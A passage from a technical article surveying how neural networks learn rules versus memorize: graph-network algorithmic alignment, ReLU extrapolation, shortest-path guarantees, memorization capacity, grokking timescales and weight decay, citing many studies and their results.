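A graph network's module only has to learn $(x-y)^2$, because the architecture does the summing. This is one term with $\beta = (1,-1)$ and $p = 2$, and it adds $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the numerator of the bound. A plain MLP has to learn the entire sum, which has one such term for each ordered pair of different objects. With 25 objects there are 600 pairs, so the terms add 2,400 to the numerator. For $\ell$ objects, the plain network's bound is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$.

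The plain network has to learn the same function about $\ell^2$ times, once for each pair of positions in its input. Learning to compare objects 1 and 2 does not determine how it compares objects 3 and 4. The graph network uses the same weights for both comparisons, so part of what makes a rule general is built into its architecture.

The comparison is between two upper bounds, though. A larger upper bound does not prove that the plain network needs more examples, so the theory also depends on experiments.

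### Tasks of increasing complexity

Xu and colleagues tested the theory with ordinary training, without intermediate labels. They tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so any difference in test accuracy came from how well the networks generalized.

The easiest task used sets of 25 treasures, each with a location, a value and a color. The networks had to give the difference between the highest and lowest values. After 50,000 training examples, the plain MLP scored 9% on new sets and Deep Sets scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the plain MLP scored 100%, because it no longer needed an architecture suited to finding the highest and lowest values and only had to subtract one fixed input from another.

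Next, the networks had to name the colors of the two treasures farthest apart. Deep Sets dropped to 21%, while graph networks scored over 90%. Deep Sets processes each object separately and then adds the results, but a sum $f(x) + f(y)$ cannot be a distance. A distance is zero exactly when two objects coincide. If the sum had this property, then $f(x) + f(x)$ would be zero for every $x$, so $f$ would be zero everywhere and every pair of objects would be at distance zero.

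The third task was a game in which a player fights ever stronger monsters and must find the route to a particular one with the lowest total cost. This is a shortest-path problem, except that the network also has to learn the cost of each move. Only graph networks with at least four rounds generalized well. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of a four-round network by 23% and the accuracy of Deep Sets by 0.2%.

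The standard algorithm needs seven rounds for these routes, yet four rounds unexpectedly did almost as well as seven (94% against 95%). Xu and colleagues correctly explain that an algorithm can search from both ends and meet in the middle, which halves the number of rounds. The theory's predictions therefore depend on which algorithms the researcher thinks of, since anyone considering only the standard one would have predicted that four rounds were too few.

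The hardest task, subset sum, was to decide whether any subset of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 adds up to zero. Graph networks did poorly, while a network designed to check every subset scored 98%. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to subset sum being NP-hard, which places it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. They argue that graph networks match dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones, and that dynamic programming cannot solve NP-hard problems.

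This explanation overlooks the fact that dynamic programming can solve subset sum when the numbers are small, by keeping track of which totals are reachable. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) treat the knapsack problem, a close relative that is also NP-hard, as a shortest-path problem on a larger graph, where each node represents the items considered so far and a running total. The graph networks in the subset-sum experiment had a node for each number but none for the totals, which may be the real reason they failed.

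A small independent test also supports the theory. In *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment*, Li and Littman (2021) trained networks to rank the squares of a slippery grid by how much reward an agent could expect from each. Their graph network, whose rounds match a standard planning algorithm, needed fewer training examples than an MLP. On an 8 × 8 grid, the MLP's accuracy dropped severely.

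### Straight lines outside the training range

All these tests drew their new inputs from the training distribution. Outside it, a network's behavior depends much more on what its units compute. Most of the networks discussed here use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate as long as no unit switches between these two cases. On any straight line away from the origin, the units eventually stop switching, so the output eventually becomes linear.

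That argument doesn't show how soon this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate for two-layer ReLU networks. Start at the origin, go a distance $t$ in the direction $v$ to reach $x_0 = tv$, and then take a further step $h$. There is a fixed slope $\beta_v$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \qquad \text{for } t = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

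Going about twice as far out is enough to halve the deviation from a straight line. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, for which training amounts to kernel regression, the method used in the rules-and-facts model. Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths by fitting straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The fit was nearly perfect ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the predictions became linear almost immediately beyond that range.

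For example, suppose a network matches $x^2$ perfectly between −1 and 1. The slope at 1 is 2, so if the network continues with that slope, it outputs 5 at $x = 3$, where the right answer is 9. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a corner at zero but is straight along every line from the origin.

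Even to learn a linear function, a ReLU network needs suitable training data. The network can have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so positive examples alone don't determine the slope on the negative side. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input constant, the extrapolation errors were much larger. Photographs that show camels only in deserts leave the same kind of gap, because they include no camels in other settings.

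Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size, changes how a network fails on inputs far from its training data. Many networks use it, including most language models. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one layer normalization step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound, however extreme the input. In the paper's experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalization soon leveled off. Leveling off prevents absurdly large outputs, but the outputs can still be wrong, as they are when the correct rule is a sloped straight line.

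*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift toward a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Straight-line extrapolation is therefore specific to particular architectures.

### Shortest paths and built-in minimums

If ReLU modules extrapolate only straight lines, an architecture can still extrapolate a complicated algorithm by performing the nonlinear steps itself. Shortest paths are the standard example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph, such as every town on a road map. In each round, every node $u$ updates its distance using its neighbors $v$ and the lengths $w(v,u)$ of the connecting roads:

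$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big]$$

Say the road from A to B has length 2, the road from B to C has length 1, and a direct road from A to C has length 5. After one round from A, the distance to B is 2 and the distance to C is 5. In the second round, the path to C through its neighbor B has length $2 + 1 = 3$, which replaces the 5.

A graph network that takes the minimum over neighbors instead of the sum has almost the same form:

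$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v}\, \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, w(v,u)\right)$$

When a network finds shortest routes by taking the minimum over neighbors, its module only has to learn to add a distance and a road length, which is a linear function. If the module learns this correctly, it also works for roads a hundred times longer, and the minimum is exact at any scale. A network that sums over neighbors can reproduce the minimum only if its modules learn a nonlinear function, and ReLU modules generally get such functions wrong outside their training range.

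Xu and colleagues generalized this into the hypothesis that a network can extrapolate if its architecture or input format supplies the nonlinear steps, leaving its modules only linear functions to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. They proved it for a simplified version of one task, finding the largest number of neighbors any node has. For shortest paths, their evidence was experimental. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, but networks that used sums did not. The built-in minimum mattered less within the training range.

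Errors also depended on the training graphs. On the neighbor-counting task, errors were higher when every training graph was a ring or had exactly four neighbors per node, because such graphs provide too little variety. On the shortest-path task, errors were lowest when the training graphs had medium density.

The nonlinear step can also go into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network has to combine masses with distances in a nonlinear way, and graph networks did this badly for unseen masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then gave the network the quantity

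$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\|x_v - x_u\|^3}$$

for each pair of bodies, where $m_v$ is the mass of body $v$ and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the positions. This adds no information, because the network already had the masses and positions, but it leaves only linear steps to learn, and extrapolation improved.

Success of this kind is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. In the shortest-path network, the researchers built in the repeated rounds and the minimum operation, so training had to find only the addition.

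### The hash-and-look-up objection

*Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) objects that the 2019 theory defines sample complexity using training and test inputs from the same distribution, so a network could align well with a procedure that fails on inputs from other distributions. For example, one procedure for judging which of two pictured objects is larger converts each object to a code and looks up the stored answer for that pair of codes. Another reduces each object to a single number, its size, and compares the numbers. According to the paper, a large MLP can learn either procedure from few examples, but the look-up procedure has no entries for sizes absent from the training data.

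The paper compared an ordinary MLP with a network that has a built-in comparator, which reduces each object to one number and passes the difference between the two numbers to a small module. Both networks received the same image features. They trained on 60,000 pairs of simple shapes from the lower part of an attribute's range and were then tested on shapes from the upper part.

| Attribute compared | Ordinary MLP, unseen range | Comparator, unseen range |
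|---|---|---|
| Size | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Horizontal position | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| Color intensity | 78.5% | 97.7% |

For the size task, the paper also varied the amount of training data. The number of examples a network needed to reach a given accuracy within the training range did not predict its accuracy outside that range.

The 2019 theorem guarantees nothing about inputs from a distribution other than the training one. Wittig and colleagues likewise say that existing analyses of this type give mainly in-distribution guarantees. The 2020 extrapolation results are consistent with this limitation, since they replace the condition "easy to learn" with the stricter condition "linear". The comparator meets much of that condition because subtraction is built into it.

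The look-up procedure is less of a problem than the objection suggests. A table indexed by whole images would also fail on new images of familiar sizes, so it would need far too many examples to count as well aligned. The objection works if the code groups images by size, because this dataset has only six sizes and a table covering every ordered pair needs just 36 entries. So tables indexed by a shared property can do well in-distribution, as the layered lookup tables did on images.

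The ordinary MLP in the experiment got about four in five size comparisons right in a range where a table would have had no entries, which suggests that it had learned something more general but less accurate than a table. For arithmetic-like tasks, *Tropical Attention* (2025) treats success on unseen values as the clearest evidence that a network has learned a rule and not a table. Failure on unseen values is much weaker evidence of a table, because the network may have learned a wrong rule. A ReLU network that continues $x^2$ as a straight line fails for this reason, as does a network that learns "add, but never exceed 4".

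The comparator's advantage also has limits. The part of the network that processes images had already trained, without labels, on the full range of shapes, so only the comparison was new. On visual IQ puzzles with eight possible answers, the comparator scored 25.9% outside the training range, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier network and 12.5% for guessing.

As a remedy, the paper proposes counting how many examples a network needs when its training data cover only part of the range and the test covers all of it. This would reveal a lookup table, but it requires correct answers from outside the training range, so it measures extrapolation rather than predicting it.

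### When a low training loss guarantees the rule

More recent work on shortest paths does predict extrapolation from training results. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied graph networks with a built-in minimum and added a penalty for every nonzero weight:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average error on the training graphs} + \eta \times \text{number of nonzero weights}$$

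There is a small set of training graphs, mostly simple chains, for which any network whose loss is close enough to the minimum provably carries out Bellman–Ford on every graph, whatever its size. The network's relative error is at most proportional to the gap between its loss and the minimum.

The proof is a counting argument. To carry out $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford, a network with $L$ layers and $m$-layer modules needs $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights, which is only 10 when all three numbers are 2. Nerem and colleagues show that no network can fit the training graphs with fewer. A network near the minimum therefore has exactly this many, and each round reduces to adding a multiple of the road length, taking the minimum and rescaling. The training graphs then force the multipliers to values that reproduce the algorithm, so the network cannot implement a table or a different rule.

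A perfect training score alone could not rule these out. The guarantee comes from combining the architecture, the chosen examples and the penalty.

In practice, Nerem and colleagues trained with a smoother penalty on the total size of the weights. For two rounds of Bellman–Ford, the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it, on a test set that included complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. On sparse random graphs, the error stayed near 0.02 even without the penalty as the graphs grew from 100 to 1,000 nodes, so the architecture alone seems to have handled the larger size. But when they ran the trained network three times in a row to get six rounds, the error at 1,000 nodes rose to 0.095 without the penalty and stayed at 0.004 with it.

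Wittig and colleagues extended such guarantees to other algorithms, including a version of PageRank, which scores web pages by their links. Their general proof requires that neither the network nor the algorithm changes its output sharply between similar graphs, and that every possible graph, however large, is similar to one in a finite training set. For a graph $x$ and a similar training graph $x_i$, the network $f$ and the algorithm $f^*$ then satisfy

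$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

Of the three differences on the right, the first and last are small because the graphs are similar, and the middle one is small because the network fits its training data. Large graphs differ from the training graphs in size, but not in any way that matters for the algorithm. For $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford, $K + 1$ training graphs are enough, although the road lengths in them grow exponentially with $K$.

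Wittig and colleagues also prove that some architectures cannot learn the task. A standard graph network cannot determine where the distances start if its input doesn't mark the source node. On random graphs with 64 nodes, such a network had an error of 0.97, compared with 0.003 for one with a marked source.

These theorems apply to networks that have reached a low enough loss. Neither paper proves that ordinary training reaches that loss, though it did in their experiments, which covered only two or three rounds.

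### Teaching the steps directly

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to cover training. They do this by teaching each step separately, much as the 2019 theorem assumes. They train small modules on the individual instructions a node must follow, with no graphs in the training data, then average many trained modules and use the result at every node of a graph network. The network rounds its outputs to 0 or 1 after each step, which removes small errors before they build up.

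If its modules are infinitely wide, such a network provably runs the whole algorithm without error, with high probability. The result covers Bellman–Ford and many other algorithms in which nodes exchange messages with their neighbors. It holds only when the number of neighbors per node and the amount of memory stay within fixed limits, and someone must first write out the algorithm as instructions.

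Researchers can also encode a known algorithm in a network's starting weights and limit how far training can move them, as *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) does. The bound on the gap between training and test error is then proportional to $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $R$ is how far the weights can move and $M$ is the number of training examples. Halving $R$ gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples. The guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution.

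Networks trained with labels for intermediate steps don't always learn to follow those steps. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard graph network to sort lists of 16 numbers by insertion sort, which moves one number at a time into its place. The training data included the correct state after every step. Over 1,000 training updates, the error on the final answers fell quickly, but the error on the intermediate states hardly improved.

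Mylonas and Spyropoulos then read out the network's answer before it had finished. After four steps, it had the correct order for 32 of 64 lists. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on all 64 lists, so the network was sorting by some other method. Its architecture may have encouraged this, since it connected every number to every other, which makes it possible to find each number's place in one round by counting how many others are smaller.

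They then built a network that fits insertion sort much more closely. It connects each number mainly to its neighbors in the list, moves the numbers by exact swaps, and after every step rounds each position's state to one of a few options. Trained only on lists of 16, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. But it needed an extra training signal about the state of the algorithm's inner loop. Without that signal, the same architecture could still represent the right rule but did not learn it, and it failed even on lists of 16.

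## How model size, data and learning speed decide between memorizing and generalizing

Even when an architecture suits a rule, a network with enough weights can store the training answers instead. In the simplest account, the outcome depends on whether a lookup table fits in the weights. The table takes more bits as the training set grows, while a rule does not, so once the training set is large enough, the network can get a perfect training score only by finding the rule. On this account, small networks and large training sets favor rules, and a large network with a small training set memorizes.

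Researchers can test this idea by measuring how much a network stores. If storage capacity decides whether a network memorizes or generalizes, the switch between the two should happen at the size where the lookup table just fills the network.

### Measuring capacity in bits

To measure capacity, researchers train networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find. Suppose each label is one of $V$ equally likely options. Writing a label down takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the network gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability $q_i$, someone with access to the network needs only $-\log_2 q_i$ bits. The saving over all $n$ examples is the amount the network has memorized:

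$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\log_2 V + \log_2 q_i\right)$$

With 115 options, a network that guesses at random saves no bits per example, one that gives the right label a probability of one half saves 5.85, and one that is certain of the right label saves 6.85. A network stores almost all of a small training set. As the set grows, $M$ levels off, and its maximum is the network's capacity.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, put the capacity of GPT-style language models at about 3.6 bits per weight. By that figure, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the largest they trained, could store about 675 megabytes. They also trained models on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized until their capacity was full. Beyond that point they began to generalize, and the amount they stored about particular examples fell. This is what the simple account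 predicts. (Morris and colleagues call the change grokking, but it comes with more data, whereas grokking in modular addition comes with longer training on the same data.)

*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff in tiny transformers. The smallest of four networks learned addition and subtraction well enough to solve all 40 withheld problems pairing 5 with 7, but it could not memorize a set of facts. The three larger networks memorized the facts but got every withheld problem wrong. One of them, with 5,260 weights, had briefly solved a couple of the withheld additions early in training before losing the ability. Its size did not change during training, so capacity alone cannot explain the loss.

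Capacity also depends on how a network is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly. Their networks stored random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for the larger datasets.

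Basareh and colleagues emphasize a more dramatic result, that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each item. A network needed only 4,617 weights to store 49,920 facts, not counting its embedding table, which holds one such list for every item. That would be about 150 bits per weight. But the embedding table grew with the number of facts and held 99% of the weights, so we can infer little about total storage from the exponential growth.

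In one of their datasets of structured facts, every relation was symmetric, as "sibling" is, so half the facts followed from the other half. Networks could memorize this dataset at a smaller width than random facts required, but only after the researchers had tuned settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, symmetric facts needed the same width as random ones. So a regularity in the data reduces the width a network needs only if the network learns to use it during training.

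### Small networks that generalize with room to spare

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the simple account directly, and it failed. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime $p$. Here $a/b$ means the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$. Modulo 5, for example, 1/3 is 2, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves a remainder of 1. Since $b$ cannot be zero, there are $p(p-1)$ pairs, and Song and Ye trained on a random half of them. Storing the answers as a table takes

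$$K = \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\,\log_2(p+2)$$

bits, where $p+2$ counts the numbers and two symbols, for "divided by" and "equals". For $p = 113$, this is 6,328 answers at 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits.

On random labels, the capacity of these networks rose by 0.785 bits for each added weight. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 weights to store the table for $p = 113$. This rate is far below 3.6 bits per weight, possibly because Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The same architecture might store more under a different training procedure.

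The simple account fits the smallest networks that learned both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. They had slightly too few weights to store the table, so they must have found a more compact solution. The account also predicts that networks with more than 55,000 weights should memorize first, but networks somewhat above that size did not. They reached high accuracy on held-out pairs at least as early as on the training pairs, even though they had room for the whole table.

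Song and Ye measured the delay between reaching 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 98% on held-out pairs, and counted a network size as grokking consistently if all ten runs had a delay. For $p = 113$, networks with 138,000 weights met this standard, with two and a half times as many weights as the lookup table needs. The shortest of their ten delays was two epochs (passes through the training data). "Grokking" in this study therefore includes much shorter delays than the thousands of epochs in Nanda and colleagues' experiment.

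### Time to memorize and time to generalize

Song and Ye propose that speed matters more than room. For a network with $P$ weights, they define two timescales:

- $T_{\text{mem}}(P,p)$ is the number of epochs it takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels, with as many examples as the division task has training pairs.
- $T_{\text{gen}}(P,p)$ is the number of epochs it takes to reach 99% accuracy on held-out pairs in the division task.

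If the time to learn the rule, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is shorter than the time to memorize, $T_{\text{mem}}$, the network should learn the rule before it memorizes, whatever its capacity. If $T_{\text{mem}}$ is shorter, the network should memorize first and grok later. The changeover should come at the network size where the two times are equal.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, this crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the observed changeovers and predicted them better than table size did, but it was typically about 48% too high. The test is also not fully independent, because $T_{\text{gen}}$ and the delay come from the same record of held-out accuracy. For modular addition and multiplication, the crossing point again ranked the primes well but was not clearly a better predictor than table size. The timescales are a better guide than capacity for division, but using them to predict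 actual network sizes requires recalibration for each task and training setup.

Song and Ye found that the time to memorize depends almost entirely on the share of a network's capacity that the table would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.068\, e^{11.109 f}, \qquad f = \frac{K}{0.785\,P}$$

For $p = 113$, a network with 200,000 weights has $f = 0.276$, and the formula gives about 259 epochs. With one million weights, $f$ falls to 0.055 and the formula gives about 22 epochs. Song and Ye also ran random-label tests at a few other sizes, with two networks at each size.

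| Weights | Share of capacity, $f$ | Epochs to memorize, by the formula | Epochs to memorize, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,700 | 0.56 | outside its range | more than 30,000 |
| 113,500 | 0.49 | 2,670 | about 11,100 |
| 146,000 | 0.38 | 800 | 814 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 259 | – |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 22 | – |
| 1,544,000 | 0.036 | 18 | 17 |

The formula's predictions are accurate for the larger networks but far too low at 113,500 weights. Song and Ye fitted it only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs, which excluded the slowest quarter or so. The networks in the top row had nearly twice the weights they needed to memorize the labels but still had not done so after 30,000 epochs, so their spare capacity was of little use.

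### Why larger networks memorize first

A larger network memorizes faster because the same lookup table takes up a smaller share of its capacity. Song and Ye suggest interference as the mechanism. All the examples share the same weights, so a change that helps the network store one answer can damage others, which it then has to relearn.

In their simplified model, a weight update is a direction in a space with $P$ dimensions, and protecting one stored answer removes the part of the update that lies along $c$ of those dimensions. If the protected directions are random, an average share $1 - c/P$ of the update's squared length survives. After $n$ stored answers, the surviving share is

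$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{P}\right)^n \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If progress slows in proportion to the share of each update that survives, the time to memorize grows as $e^{nc/P}$. Song and Ye take $c$ to be the number of wrong answers the network has to keep below the right one, which is 114 for $p = 113$. With 6,328 answers, about 2.7% of an update survives in a network with 200,000 weights, and 49% in a network with a million. The smaller network should take about 18 times as long, while the fitted formula gives a factor of 12. The rough agreement is encouraging for such a crude model, but Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the data, and real networks don't protect random directions.

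The time to generalize also falls as networks grow, but in the middle of the range it falls more slowly. Their fitted law is

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02 \times 10^8 \; p^{-0.452}\, P^{-1.11}$$

With 200,000 weights and $p = 113$, the estimated time to learn the rule is about 125 epochs, half the time needed to memorize, so the network should learn the rule first. The 138,000-weight networks show that the changeover actually happens at a smaller size than this. Networks well above that size clearly memorize first. In a single run with 554,000 weights, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and held-out accuracy did so at epoch 95. A larger network can represent the rule at least as easily as a smaller one, but it finishes memorizing sooner, and weight decay then has to move it from the lookup table toward the rule.

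### Larger primes and the end of consistent grokking

Raising $p$ makes the table longer, which slows memorization, while the time to generalize falls slightly. Song and Ye used their laws to predict what happens beyond the primes they had fitted. For this they used a second fit of the memorization time, $2.94\,e^{15.5f}$, made over a range that includes fuller networks. Setting the two times equal, taking logarithms and writing $x$ for $15.5f$ gives

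$$x - 1.11 \ln x = R(p)$$

where $R(p)$ collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side is never less than about 0.99, its value at $x = 1.11$. $R$ is about 2.1 for $p = 113$, so there are network sizes at which the two times are equal. As $p$ rises, $R$ falls, and it drops below 0.99 at $p \approx 168$. Beyond that prime, the laws have no crossing. The rule should come first at every network size, and no size should grok consistently.

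The estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 149 to 193, and depends on extrapolating the formulas to emptier networks than those in the second fit. Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. At 173, 181 and 191, five sizes did, so 168 is not a sharp limit.

The result for the prime 197 also depends on how strictly one defines consistency. With 3.3 million weights, eight of the ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs. A separate analysis with five runs per model size counted this size as consistent. The trend toward less grokking at larger primes is well supported, but the claim that grokking stops at every model size is not.

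Shortening the table again tests the reasoning better. Song and Ye did this by keeping $p = 197$ and training on fewer of the pairs, with five runs per size. Networks again grokked consistently, starting at about 760,000 weights with 40% of the pairs and at about 107,000 weights with 25%. Less data makes memorizing quicker, so smaller networks can do it before they find the rule.

### More data delays memorization in image generators

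The same two timescales appear in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce the training images. For *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorized if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to any other.

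In a network with four million weights, the generated faces became good after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of training photographs. Copies of training images appeared only after about 300 updates per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the network therefore makes good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 updates. With 32,768 photographs, copying should begin at around 10 million updates, long after most people would have stopped training.

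Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorization came later in larger training sets even when every update used every photograph, with the delay still growing in proportion to the size of the set. The delay therefore can't be explained just by the network seeing each photograph fewer times. They attribute it to the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn smooth functions, which depend little on which particular photographs are in the training set. A function that reproduces individual photographs is much more jagged, and more so for larger sets.

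This order is the reverse of grokking, since further training turns a general solution into a memorized one. Network size also has a different effect than in grokking. Widening the network sped up generalization and memorization by the same factor, so the number of photographs at which they take equally long hardly changed over the sizes tested. Capacity still limits memorization, which never happens above a certain number of photographs that depends on the network.

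### Few training tasks or many

The variety of tasks in the training data matters as well as the number of examples, especially for in-context learning, in which a network works out a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. A network trained on only a few tasks can learn to recognize which one the examples come from and apply a stored solution. This works on new inputs from those tasks but fails on a new task.

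Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of $K$ chains, then tested them on sequences from new chains.

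A network can do this task by identifying the chain and using its stored probabilities, or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. If state 3 has come up 20 times and state 7 followed it 15 times, the estimate for 7 after 3 is about 75%. Estimating works for any chain, but identifying works better for the training chains because recognizing a chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating all its probabilities. Memorizing therefore gives the lowest training loss as long as the network has enough capacity to store the training chains.

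The networks learned to identify the training chains when there were few of them, but abruptly learned the general estimator when there were more than about 94. Gibson and colleagues traced each solution to its own circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them. The memorizing circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this list with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain's probabilities.

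The threshold of 94 comes from a race. The time to learn the general estimator was the same for any number of chains above it, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. An early lead also grows. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

When circuit $a$ does better, training raises $\vartheta$. Circuit $b$ then learns more slowly, because its learning speed is proportional to $1-\vartheta$. At the threshold, this made the outcome depend on the network's random starting point. Of 64 networks that differed only in that starting point, some learned the estimator early and others had not learned it after 50,000 updates.

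Gibson and colleagues then changed how quickly the network learned to generalize and to memorize. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain raised the threshold tenfold. This is stronger evidence for a race than the correlations from modular division, because the researchers changed the speeds directly.

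With between 94 and several thousand chains, the networks learned the general estimator but later drifted back to memorizing, which gave a lower training loss. This took longer with more chains, and from the trend Gibson and colleagues estimate that it would never happen above about 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks had memorized, gives about 5,000. This upper threshold does seem to depend on how much the network has room to memorize. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the chain's identity into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. So the simple account is right about networks that train for long enough, but learning speed decides which solution a network learns first, and the threshold for that is more than fifty times lower.

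Other in-context tasks show similar transitions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that, for a regression problem, the number of training tasks needed does not depend on the distribution the test tasks come from.

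Varied data can also keep a network from learning a wrong rule that fits every training example. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies training sequences in which two lengths always match, so a network could get every answer right using only positions. That method fails on test sequences where the lengths differ. The paper proves that a simplified transformer still learns the general mechanism if the training lengths are varied enough, which roughly means that no single length dominates.

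However, networks take longer to learn from varied data. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small transformers learned facts embedded in various text templates and then had to recall them in templates where those facts had never appeared. The most varied training data gave the best results only when training was long enough; with shorter training, moderate variety worked better. When the researchers took a network trained on uniform data and retrained only its last layer on varied data, it still failed on new combinations of fact and template.

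## How weight decay favors general rules

The relative speeds of memorizing and generalizing, which Song and Ye measured, determine which solution a network learns first. They don't explain why a network that has already memorized its training answers later switches to a rule. By then its training accuracy is perfect, so something other than accuracy must drive the switch. The leading candidate is the size of the weights. A lookup table and a rule can give identical answers on the training set but need weights of different sizes, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

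### Grokking as first observed

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Held-out accuracy sometimes rose only after hundreds of thousands of updates, and the delay was longer with less training data or weaker weight decay.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) reproduced the effect with a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, training on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy stayed near 20% for thousands of updates and passed 99% only at update 33,000. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so 20% is well above chance, though they describe it as close to chance. The more likely explanation is that this network, like the one He and colleagues studied, ignores the order of the two numbers, so memorizing the training pairs also gives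 it the right answers to their mirror images, which make up about a fifth of the held-out pairs.

The delay varies greatly even when only the random starting weights change. In four of five runs of this network, it was 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 updates. The fifth run still hadn't generalized when training stopped at 400,000.

### Two circuits with different costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that grokking happens when three conditions hold: the network can form both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that fit the training data, it learns the generalizing circuit more slowly, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient. A more efficient circuit produces equally strong outputs with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

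The strength of an output matters even after every answer is right. For each possible answer the network computes a score, called a logit, and it converts the logits into probabilities. With 113 possible answers, if the correct logit is 5 above all the others, the correct answer gets a probability of 57%. Doubling all the logits makes the gap 10 and the probability 99.5%. The network's answer is the same in both cases, but its loss falls from 0.56 to 0.005. So training continues to push the logits up, usually by making the weights larger, while weight decay pushes the weights down. For $D$ training examples, the full loss is

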